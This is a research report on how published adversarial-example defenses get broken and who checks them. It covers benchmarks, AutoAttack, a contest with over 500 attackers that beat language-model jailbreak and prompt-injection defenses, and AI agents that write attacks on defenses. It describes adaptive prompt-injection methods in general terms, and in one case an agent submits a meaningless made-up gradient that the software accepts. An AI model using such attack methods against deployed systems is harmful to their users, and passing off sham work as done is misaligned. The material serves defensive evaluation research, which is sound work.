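Favorable descriptions of broken defenses can also mislead, though less seriously, when they give no figures. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) warns in general terms that many defenses fail against more adaptable attacks, but it describes MagNet as successfully combining detection and restoration against adversaries who cannot see inside the model. Carlini and Wagner had already beaten MagNet without access to its parameters.

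The new paper's approach, translating one image into another, is close to MagNet's restoration step. An old idea may work better in a new form, but readers can't judge whether the new version avoids the earlier one's problem unless they know how the earlier one failed.

### Retractions and amendments

Authors rarely correct a paper after someone breaks its defense. Tramèr, who presented the thirteen-defense study at a USENIX event in August 2020, knew of about 40 publicly broken defenses that year. One team had retracted its paper before publication, and one had amended its preprint. Tramèr also said researchers were reusing ideas from broken defenses.

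The table of break papers earlier in this report also reaches 40 defenses by February 2020, although the two lists may differ. Two corrections out of about 40 is about 5%. Nobody appears to have repeated the count since, so it is unclear whether authors have become more willing to correct their papers.

The conferences have no errata, so the official versions stay the same, but authors can post a new version of a preprint whenever they like. Nearly all the teams in the 2020 study accepted the attacks, so disagreement is unlikely to explain why preprints go uncorrected. A more likely reason is that an amendment takes time and draws attention to a failure, while authors lose nothing by leaving the paper alone.

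Two later corrections, to the honeypot paper and to the attack on the multi-resolution ensemble, came while the authors were still working on their papers. These two cases are weak evidence that criticism is more likely to change a paper if it arrives early.

Retraction would often be excessive, because a paper with a broken defense may still contain a useful idea, and its authors may have reported their tests honestly. A dated note giving the lower accuracy and naming the attack would be enough to stop later authors from copying the old figure by mistake.

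### RobustML

Two public records outside the papers list some of these corrections. RobustML lists white-box defenses with public code, with one column for each defense's claims and another for outside analyses. Its README describes it as a community-maintained catalog of defenses and the attacks that break them, and anyone can submit a new entry.

The catalog repeats refuted figures too. Its row for distillation gives the original claim that attacks succeed only 0.45% of the time. But unlike the survey's table, it also has a place for analyses that contradict the claim.

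RobustML lists fourteen published papers and, on a separate page, four preprints. Nine of these eighteen are among the broken defenses counted earlier: distillation, both of the CVPR 2018 defenses, five from the ICLR study, and adversarial logit pairing. The catalog includes none of the thirteen defenses from the 2020 study. In December 2025 the site was still online, but its newest published paper was from NeurIPS 2019.

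### RobustBench

RobustBench is larger and more recent. Its main CIFAR-10 table covers 98 defended models and one undefended model. It ranks the models by best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any recorded attack has produced, and also lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack.

It has no column for the original claims, so a reader can see that a model is weak but not that it was said to be stronger. Three defenses on the main table also appear in RobustML, so their claims can be compared with later results. Mądry's adversarial training fell from a claimed 46% to 44%, and a 2019 variant fell from 54% to 49%. The third defense, by Mustafa and colleagues, fell from 32% to 0.28%. The tested models may differ slightly in that case, since their accuracies on ordinary pictures are not quite the same, but this could hardly explain such a large drop.

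For 82 of the 98 defended models, the lowest known accuracy under attack is the AutoAttack result. This could mean that other attacks did no better, or that nobody tried any. In twelve of the remaining sixteen cases, the lower figure came from the original authors' own tests and was at most 0.4 percentage points below AutoAttack's. In the other four, the difference was between 2 and 11 points. One of these four is k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

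The other three large differences involve components that researchers added to already robust models. Two involve MeanSparse, an operation inserted into a trained network. In the third, the defense by Kang and colleagues from the test-time study adds a block based on a differential equation. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table has another MeanSparse entry. In all four cases, the leaderboard also includes the original model, which can serve as the baseline.

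| Addition and dataset | Original model | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger model (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller model (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Kang and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Every addition seems to improve the original model by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but the combined models all score 0.4 to 2.4 points below the original under the best known attacks. The larger MeanSparse model would rank first on the CIFAR-10 table if the ranking used only AutoAttack.

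A later author who copied the AutoAttack column would report improvements that disappear in the next column. These figures don't prove that the additions do harm, because the smallest deficits may be chance and people may not have attacked the original models as hard.

RobustBench leaves out many of the defenses that attackers have broken. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept a defense only if it generally has usable gradients, involves no randomness and does not run an optimization loop during classification. They write that defenses that violate these rules often only make gradient attacks harder.

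The rules make a standard test more trustworthy, but they exclude several defenses from the 2018 ICLR study because those defenses relied on randomness or on such loops. Readers therefore can't use the leaderboard to find out whether a randomized defense has failed. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, so even the defenses that meet the rules are mostly missing.

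RobustBench remains online but shows few signs of recent work. In April 2026 the newest entries in its CIFAR-10 table were from 2024. In August 2025 Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, listed the last change to the project's code as March 31 of that year. PyPI (2025), the public repository for Python software, lists a release on April 11, 2025, which was still the latest a year later.

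Both records are about classifiers, and the *RobustBench* paper limits its leaderboard to images. Neither covers language-model defenses such as SmoothLLM, so anyone using such a defense as a baseline has to look elsewhere for the best attack on it.

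## Tests of substitutes: attack suites, contests and AI agents

Most of the lowest accuracies on RobustBench come from AutoAttack, a program that runs the same four attacks on every defense and requires no tuning. Croce and Hein designed it so that non-experts could test a defense properly. Other researchers have since tried holding contests with hundreds of human attackers and using AI agents that read a defense's code and write the attack themselves.

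### The four attacks in AutoAttack

In an ordinary gradient attack, the user chooses the step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. AutoAttack's first attack sets the step size automatically. It starts at twice the perturbation budget and checks at intervals whether the model's error is still growing. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

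The second attack searches in the same way but maximizes a different quantity. When a network is very confident, the usual measure of its error becomes so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The replacement depends only on the relative sizes of the network's scores for different categories, so scaling up all the scores doesn't flatten it. One CIFAR-10 defense had an accuracy of 81% on clean pictures, 80% under the first attack and 41% under the second.

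The third attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes to each picture. AutoAttack counts a picture as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, found lower accuracy than the original authors had reported for 48 of the 49 models that involved no randomness. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The accuracy of one defense for handwritten digits fell from 64% to 0%. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's authors had obtained by restarting a gradient attack 180 times. In nine further tests of randomized models,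 AutoAttack always found lower accuracy than reported, seven times by more than 10 points.

This study had only two authors, yet it tested far more models than any earlier break paper. They still depended on other people for the models, and several defense teams did not reply or had neither a model nor code to share. Most of the defenses they tested used adversarial training, which changes how a model learns but not how it classifies a picture. Such a defense usually has nothing for an attacker to adapt to, so many of AutoAttack's targets were the kind that least needed an expert.

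### Defenses that needed a tailored attack

In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that no tool could fully test a defense. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied. It only partly succeeded against two of those four, which their own attacks broke completely.

One of the clearest differences was on k-winners-take-all, a network whose output jumps when the picture changes even slightly, so the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to how to change the picture. AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks left accuracies between 32% and 79%. Its random search left a lower accuracy, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%, compared with a claimed 52.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture, which smooths out the jumps, and reduced accuracy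 to 0.16%. They may have attacked a different trained copy of the network, since the claim they tested was 50.0%. That might also explain why RobustBench's lowest figure for this defense is higher than theirs.

AutoAttack, a fixed suite, was at least competitive with the experts' tailored attack on ME-Net, a defense that hides random parts of a picture and reconstructs them before classification. AutoAttack left the ordinary version with 18% accuracy and a version with adversarial training with 26%, compared with 15% and 32% for the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The trained networks may have differed here too.

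AutoAttack could not run directly on the five detectors among the thirteen defenses. It searches for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but a detector may reject them. Deciding how to combine fooling the classifier with evading the detector is the hard part, as it was with the honeypot defense. AutoAttack also did not apply to a defense for speech recognition or to one against changes to only a few pixels.

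One of the NeurIPS reviewers agreed in general that adaptive attacks are hard to automate, but asked Tramèr and colleagues how many of the thirteen defenses needed an adaptive attack, since AutoAttack can tune a standard attack on its own. The four shared defenses are too few to give a rate, but the detectors alone bring the number to at least five.

Tramèr and colleagues also argued more generally that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. This is a good reason not to rely on any fixed suite, and Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. The argument applies much less to a program that studies each defense and designs a new attack for it. The automatic search by Yao and colleagues in 2021 was already a step toward such a program.

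### A contest with over 500 attackers

Language models had no equivalent of AutoAttack when researchers began publishing defenses for them. Some defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get an answer the model normally withholds. Others are for prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else.

Programs are much better than people at finding adversarial changes to images. With language models, however, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert humans have routinely outperformed automated attacks. It describes the automated methods of the time as slow, expensive and hard to tune. Researchers testing their own defenses mostly ran those methods unchanged or reused a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse practice than in research on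 image defenses a decade earlier.

The study tested twelve language-model defenses of several kinds. The team had three automated attack methods and a human one, and for each defense it chose the method it thought most likely to work. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The contestants succeeded in every scenario they faced, whereas a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

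Two of the defenses are meant to keep a model on the user's task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search that adapted to each defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The contest confirmed that both defenses fail, but the automated search was enough to show it.

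Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. They wanted to know whether the defenses worked at all, not how hard each was to break, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how much labor a test with less computing power would need.

The contest added hundreds of attackers, but two of the usual ones, Carlini and Tramèr, were still among the paper's fourteen authors. The group, which came from eight organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, selected the defenses and decided how to attack each one. They acknowledge that human testing on this scale is expensive and that contestants differ in skill. Researchers could occasionally hold a contest for a dozen prominent defenses, but probably not for every new paper.

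### AI agents and real research code

An AI model helped break a published defense two years before the contest. AI-Guardian, a defense for image classifiers, was published at S&P in 2023. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) showed that the defense made a model no more robust than an undefended one. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code from Carlini's instructions, and sometimes turned a vague request into code faster than he could have.

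GPT-4 saved Carlini the programming, but the break still depended on his expertise, because he had noticed warning signs in the defense's evaluation and guided the attacks.

AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark Carlini and colleagues released in March 2025, tests whether an AI agent can break a published defense from start to finish. The agent receives the defense's code, a working version of the defended model and 1,000 images, and it may also read the paper. It must return altered versions of the images, with the changes kept within a set limit. The attack succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

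The benchmark has 51 real implementations, from the code for 46 papers found in a survey of the field. Another 24 come from a Google course on testing defenses. Its teachers, Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, had rewritten published defenses to be as short and clear as possible for students.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialized agent that follows the steps a human attacker would take. It gets the defense to run in a convenient form, makes it possible to compute a gradient, tries a single step along that gradient, and then runs a full attack of many steps.

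The table shows how often this approach worked with different Claude models. The first two rows are from the March 2025 paper, and the last two are from the version that Carlini and colleagues published at ICML that July.

| Attacker | Real implementations broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
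| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The March paper reports six successes on real code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place and nine in another. Either way, the model succeeded far less often on real code than on the teaching versions.

When the agents failed on real code, they usually failed before attempting an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form and computed gradients for 22. The single-step attack worked on 13 of those, and the full attack on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it could try any attack.

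Many of the real defenses alter a picture with complicated code that the agent could not rewrite to allow gradients to be computed. Some randomized defenses gave slightly different outputs each time, so the agent did not recognize that its version was already correct. In one case it made up a gradient by summing the picture's pixel values, which the software accepted but which gave the attack no useful direction.

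The agents had particular trouble with old code. Sixteen of the real defenses use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that Google later redesigned, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Without these sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 11 out of 35, or 31%.

Lack of information about the weaknesses does not seem to have been the agents' main obstacle. Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the published paper on how to break a defense did not significantly improve its results. Human attackers also spend time on preparation, which took up about two-fifths of Carlini's honeypot recording.

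The agents were also weak at diagnosis. When a defense masked its gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found a correct fix. Its eleven successes therefore came from defenses where an ordinary gradient attack worked once the code was working. It automated much of the programming, but not the part of the job that had required an expert.

Comparing real code with teaching versions is also limited because the two sets do not contain the same defenses, so some of the difference may come from the methods rather than the code. The course had been public since 2020, so the models may have seen its exercises during training.

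An agent can also succeed on the benchmark without breaking a defense. If a model has 90% accuracy on clean pictures and 44% under attack, the agent is credited with a success even if the defense's paper claimed exactly 44%. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them, and that a success is not conclusive evidence against a method. The benchmark also includes some adversarial training, which has held up against human experts, so nobody knows how close to a 100% success rate a perfect attacker could get.

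The attempts cost an average of $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At that price, even an agent that succeeds only a fifth of the time could be worth running on every new defense, provided that nobody takes its failures as evidence of robustness.

### Automated attackers in 2026

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published AutoAdvExBench results for newer models. The newest model on the benchmark's web page of recorded agent attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even Opus 4 is missing.

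A related test suggests that difficult code is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With the usual protections switched off and a limit of two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the protections on reduced the success rates substantially, but not to zero. Attacking software differs from breaking an image defense, but both require an agent to understand a large body of unfamiliar code and get something to run.

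More direct evidence comes from language-model defenses. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, used coding assistants such as Claude Code to attack three recent defenses against prompt injection. The assistants read each defense's code, identified its assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised the attacks' success rates by up to 50–60%. The assistants did some of the diagnosis that the AutoAdvExBench agents had failed at, although on a different kind of defense.

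In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new attack algorithms. The best of these outperformed more than 30 published methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and also worked on models and tasks that the agents had not designed them for. Few of the underlying ideas were new, but attacks can succeed without new ideas. Tramèr and colleagues had also broken most of the thirteen defenses they tested with known techniques.

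Attack design suits an agent because every attempt gets a score, so the agent can keep the changes that raise it. A defense like Glaze would be harder to test this way, since Hönig and colleagues needed thousands of human judgments to tell whether their attack had worked. *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do and argues that a defense should at least withstand this kind of automated attack.

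Researchers have also packaged adaptive attackers for others to use. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides one that rewrites prompt injections to suit the defense under test, without access to the model's internals. Trials on ten defenses and five models showed that fixed tests often overestimate protection. Many of the defenses either remained insecure or made the model much less useful. An attacker with access to the internals might do more damage, so these results may still overstate how well the defenses work.

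Defense authors have started using this tool on their own work. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which proposes a detector for prompt injections, reports results against AutoDojo as well as against fixed attacks. The attacking model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had six rounds to improve each injection. A team can now run an adaptive test before publication without recruiting an experienced attacker, which was hardly possible in 2020. But the team still chooses the attacking model and the number of rounds, and has little reason to want the attack to succeed.

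Adapting attacks to a defense matters most when the defense looks strong against fixed attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defenses for two AI agents that browse the web. When a defense called SnapGuard protected one of the agents, fixed attacks succeeded only 15.9% of the time, but attacks adapted to SnapGuard succeeded 80.6% of the time. Fixed attacks were enough to expose most of the other defenses, which failed against them at least 87% of the time, so adapting the attacks made little difference.

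An automated attacker can also fail to adapt. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents that use software tools, tried AutoDojo in one setting and found that it barely improved on the original attacks. In an appendix, *APEX* explains that it left this setting out of its main adaptive tests because the setting put little extra pressure on a defense, and says that a broader test would need different attacks. The decision was reasonable, but it relied on the judgment that the attacker was weak rather than that the defense was strong, and AutoDojo's success rate could not show which was true.

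## Workload estimates: can a few attackers check a whole field?

Even a program that writes its own attacks needs people to choose its targets and judge whether a failed attack is evidence that the defense works. The number of people the field needs depends first on how many defenses it publishes. The widest search for published defenses was done to build AutoAdvExBench, whose makers wanted as many working defenses as they could find.

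### How many defenses there are

Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 papers posted to arXiv over ten years. A simple classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. The team dropped papers that did not link to code and sorted the rest by hand, keeping 211 that certainly proposed a defense and differed enough from one another to include. They got the code to run for 46 of these.

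The same team says later work has shown over thirty published defenses to be ineffective, and Tramèr knew of about forty in 2020. Either count is roughly 2% of the 1,652. The 57 broken defenses in the publication record would raise the share to 3.5%. Adding the 35 papers whose models Croce and Hein re-tested with AutoAttack, and ignoring any overlap, still leaves it below 6%.

The true share is probably higher than 2%, because the team let GPT-4o include doubtful cases to avoid missing many defenses. If half of the 1,652 papers don't propose a defense, the share doubles to about 4%. The 211 certain cases can't serve as the total, because the team had already removed papers without code and many near-duplicates. If all forty breaks Tramèr knew of were of defenses in that group, the share would be 19%, which is a generous upper limit. The search also missed defenses never posted on arXiv, and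 counting them could lower the share.

### How many people it would take

Spread over ten years, 1,652 papers come to about 165 a year. Tramèr and his three co-authors broke thirteen defenses in two months, a pace of 78 a year. At that pace, checking an average year's papers would take about 2.1 teams of four (165 ÷ 78), or eight or nine people working full time.

The four authors probably had other work during those two months. If they each spent one day a week on the study, fewer than two full-time people could do the same job. Carlini needed two and a half hours to attack the honeypot defense. At that rate, 165 attacks would take one person 413 hours, or about ten weeks.

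The yearly number of defenses has grown a lot, though, which the average doesn't show. In 2020, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each received 50 to 100 defense submissions, or 150 to 300 in total, although some rejected papers must have been submitted to more than one of them. Waseda University's list of new papers on adversarial examples grew by 2,806 between mid-September 2025 and September 1, 2026. In the AutoAdvExBench search, about 16% of the papers that might concern adversarial examples were possible defenses. At the same rate, the 2,806 papers would include about 450 possible defenses.

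That figure is very rough because the Waseda list covers attacks as well as defenses and includes any paper that a classifier scores at 40% or more. In August 2026, the additions included a study of how to detect AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

The table shows how many full-time people each combination of volume and pace would require, counting a full-time year as 52 weeks of 40 hours.

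| Papers to test each year | At 2.5 hours each | At the 2020 study's pace, if its authors worked one day a week | At the 2020 study's pace, if they worked full time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (the 211 distinct defenses with code, over ten years) | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 165 (all possible defenses, ten-year average) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 450 (rough estimate for 2025–26) | 0.5 | 4.6 | 23 |

Neither pace comes from a random sample of defenses. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen from leading conferences and had the code for all of them. An attacker who picked papers at random would often have to repair the code first, or write it from the paper's description. Carlini and colleagues gave up on most of their 211 papers after a few hours each. At three hours each, an invented but plausible figure, the abandoned papers alone would have taken about 500 hours, more than the 413 hours needed for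 a year's attacks at the honeypot pace.

Because some defenses are similar, a year's papers require fewer distinct attacks than there are papers, perhaps far fewer. Carlini and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training that change how the model learns but make no difference to an attacker, so one attack would very likely work on all of them. AutoAttack can already test many such models without an expert.

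Even the largest figure in the table is small for a field that produces thousands of papers a year. Carlini thinks hundreds or thousands of people could break these defenses. If 500 could, each would need to test about one a year to keep up with 450 papers. On these estimates, the field doesn't appear to lack the labor, but the handful of people who have repeatedly broken defenses probably couldn't cover it in their spare time.

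### Why a few attackers might be enough

The 2% figure understates what a few attackers can do if the defenses they test are representative of many others. ICLR accepted thirteen defense papers in 2018, according to a talk on the study by Athalye and colleagues. The three researchers tested nine of them and traced most of the failures to gradient masking. That finding gave readers a reason to distrust later defenses that showed signs of it.

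A general flaw discredits a defense only if people agree that the defense has it. Several teams in the 2020 study had denied that their defenses had the flaw, so somebody had to attack each one to show that it did.

Attackers also tend to pick prominent defenses. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce effort if most readers use or cite only a few dozen methods, because testing those covers most of what matters and an untested method that nobody uses does little harm. It works less well when researchers keep citing prominent defenses after someone has broken them, as they did with defensive distillation and MagNet.

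A reviewer can rule out some papers just by reading them. Carlini describes a defense paper from the 2023 S&P conference that reported attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time when the adversary could change each pixel by up to 2.5. The range from black to white is only 1, so an adversary who can change each pixel by 1 can already replace the picture with any other. The paper also claimed that an adversary who could overwrite the central 90% of a picture would fail, although almost every MNIST digit lies entirely within that area. A reviewer who knew to look for such figures could have objected within minutes.

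The experts have also tried to help others do the rest of the work. Besides the 2019 guide, Carlini and his co-authors wrote a paper mainly to help reviewers recognize an adequate evaluation, and Tramèr and colleagues released the code for their attacks. Carlini said in a 2025 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, that most attacks require only about a first course in calculus and one in linear algebra. Reading a defense's theory can even hinder an attacker, because the code often does something almost entirely different.

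In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that the field could not stop publishing defenses "that are broken by undergrads". The remark is not a count of such defenses. In 2020 Carlini had written that judging an evaluation takes experience that most machine-learning researchers don't have. Both can be true. A student may manage an attack once somebody has pointed out the weakness, but finding the weakness, or knowing when to keep trying, takes practice and is harder to teach in writing.

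### What they leave unchecked

The strongest objection to relying on a few attackers is that they leave some defenses unchecked. Attackers don't choose their targets at random, so the failures they find are poor evidence about the rest. Defenses also become harder to check over time. When Carlini and colleagues could not run a paper's code, it was usually because the software libraries were outdated or the instructions for installing the program or training the model were missing. They stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong. But if nobody attacks a defense in its first few years, attacking it may become impractical, and its published accuracy then goes untested. A small group with a long backlog will miss the chance to check many defenses.

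Conferences also add to the backlog by rewarding broad claims. As far as Carlini could tell in 2020, the only way to get a defense accepted was to claim that it worked in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Good papers with narrower claims got rejected. A defense with strong results in every threat model was unlikely to be correct, so reviewers were selecting papers that somebody would later have to refute.

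There are too few experts to review every paper, and other reviewers may not notice when a paper needs one. Carlini draws a comparison with a claimed proof that P = NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about the subject would be suspicious and ask for an expert. A claim to have stopped adversarial examples doesn't arouse the same suspicion, although researchers have failed to stop them for a decade.

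Checking a defense takes more work for a language model than for an image classifier. An adversary against an image classifier may change each pixel only up to a fixed amount, but Rando and colleagues point out that researchers almost never limit what an adversary may type into a chatbot, so testers have no natural point at which to stop searching. Testers must also check that the defended model is still useful, because a model can block every attack by refusing every request. The 2020 pace came mostly from image defenses with a simple score, so it probably overstates how quickly a few attackers could check language model defenses.

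AI agents may reduce the work each attack takes, but in ordinary software the bottleneck has moved to the people who deal with the results. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports that a project using Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by early November, of which the public record listed 217 as fixed.

### Attackers who change jobs and subjects

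As a doctoral student, Carlini worked on the security of ordinary computer systems. He told the podcast that he switched to machine learning in 2016 because it looked promising and hardly anyone was studying its security. When researchers discovered Spectre, a serious flaw in computer processors, soon afterwards, he wondered whether to go back. If he had, the publication record would look very different, because the table lists no attack by anyone else on 35 of the 57 broken defenses in the record.

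Carlini's reasons for taking up adversarial examples now apply more to newer problems. In the 2022 talk he was already asking for more attacks and defenses on practical systems. MATS, a research training program where he mentors, describes his current work at Anthropic as studying the harm people could do with, or to, language models. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison mentioned reports that Carlini and two colleagues were meeting the US Commerce Department during a dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models.

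Tramèr has also turned to language models and commercial products. He and Carlini still test defenses, including the twelve language-model defenses in the 2025 study. But Rando, Tramèr and their co-authors say the whole field has moved to language models. The usual attackers are less likely to test an image defense published today than one published in 2018.

Carlini also did the less visible work of keeping a public list of every paper on adversarial examples. He kept it for years, and it stopped updating in September 2025 at 13,697 entries. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, a research group there trained a classifier on his list and now updates its own version every week. The handover left no gap in the record, but it was an easy case because sorting papers by subject takes far less judgment than breaking defenses, and his entries provided plenty of training data.

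An attacker's employer can matter as much as the choice of subject. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He said he had kept publishing security research only by pushing it through regardless of the rules, and he blamed the company's leadership rather than his colleagues. His account means that Google had some control over what the field's most productive attacker could publish, but he gave no specifics, so it is not evidence that the company blocked a break of any particular defense.

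Carlini chose to work at Anthropic, initially for a year, partly because he could influence models before their release. He did this instead of looking for a university post or starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several possible funders. He believed Anthropic would let him publish, but admitted he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. He advised readers never to trust a company completely.

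An attacker who works for a technology company has only a slight conflict of interest when testing an image defense from a university laboratory, because the company has little to lose if the defense breaks. The conflict is more serious for language models. The attacker may have to test a defense that the employer or a competitor sells, and readers can't see which results the employer held back. Joint work helps a little, as in the 2025 study, which had authors from several competing companies, so no single company could easily have steered it. Universities employ many of the other attackers, but nobody there has the job of checking defenses year after year.

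### An offer of dinner

In his 2024 post about Sabre, Carlini wrote that he had spent nearly a quarter of his life breaking defenses, and that in 2016 he would have laughed at the idea of still doing it. He could accept having to do the job when few other people were able to. By 2024 many people were, and he found it strange that dozens of them weren't racing to attack the defenses at leading conferences.

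He tried to start such a race by offering dinner, at the next conference they both attended, to anyone who broke a new defense and sent him the attack before he had posted his own. The paper had to come from S&P, USENIX Security, CCS or NDSS, the four main security conferences, and its primary claim had to be a defense against adversarial examples. Malware classifiers and detectors of deepfakes or watermarks did not count. He left out the machine-learning conferences because they accept too many defenses. He also asked people not to rush, and said he would probably still buy dinner if a good attack arrived somewhat after his.

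Nobody appears to have publicly claimed the dinner Carlini offered. His post mentioned no winner in March 2026, almost two years after he made the offer, but a winner would have written to him privately, so someone may have won without any public record. The offer also covers few papers, since most defenses appear elsewhere, and a meal is a small reward for a careful attack. The lack of a public winner is therefore only weak evidence that capable people are unwilling to do this work, and it doesn't suggest that they can't.

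Several explanations for attackers' reluctance fit the record. The most obvious is low reward, because conferences seldom publish a paper that breaks only one defense. This would explain why attackers save up their breaks and report ten or thirteen at once, but not why Carlini kept breaking single defenses long after he had stopped needing more papers.

Social consequences may also discourage people from breaking published defenses. Carlini knew the Sabre post would not make him any friends, and he felt bad about criticizing volunteers who review papers just after finishing their own. He already had an established reputation, and a doctoral student who may one day need a job from the people whose work she has broken presumably has more to lose. Yet open conflict seems to be rare, and nearly all the teams in the 2020 study accepted the results, so the fear of conflict may deter more people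 than conflict itself.

The work has also become dull. Carlini complained in 2020 that the thirteen defenses failed in the same way as earlier ones and held no deep new lesson. He called his first attack on Sabre too simple to be interesting, and by the third he was tired of it all and barely described the attack. Boredom fits the timing better than the other explanations. The most experienced attackers turned to other subjects after 2020. By then, breaking an image defense no longer taught them much, but it was no harder or more unpopular than before. Still, boredom is hard to separate from low reward, because reviewers and attackers lose interest for the same reason.

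More than 500 people took part in the 2025 contest against language-model defenses, so many people will attack a defense when someone else has chosen the target, got it running and arranged the scoring. The participants also attacked systems in use that year, and they did so by writing prompts, without first having to install a ten-year-old version of TensorFlow.
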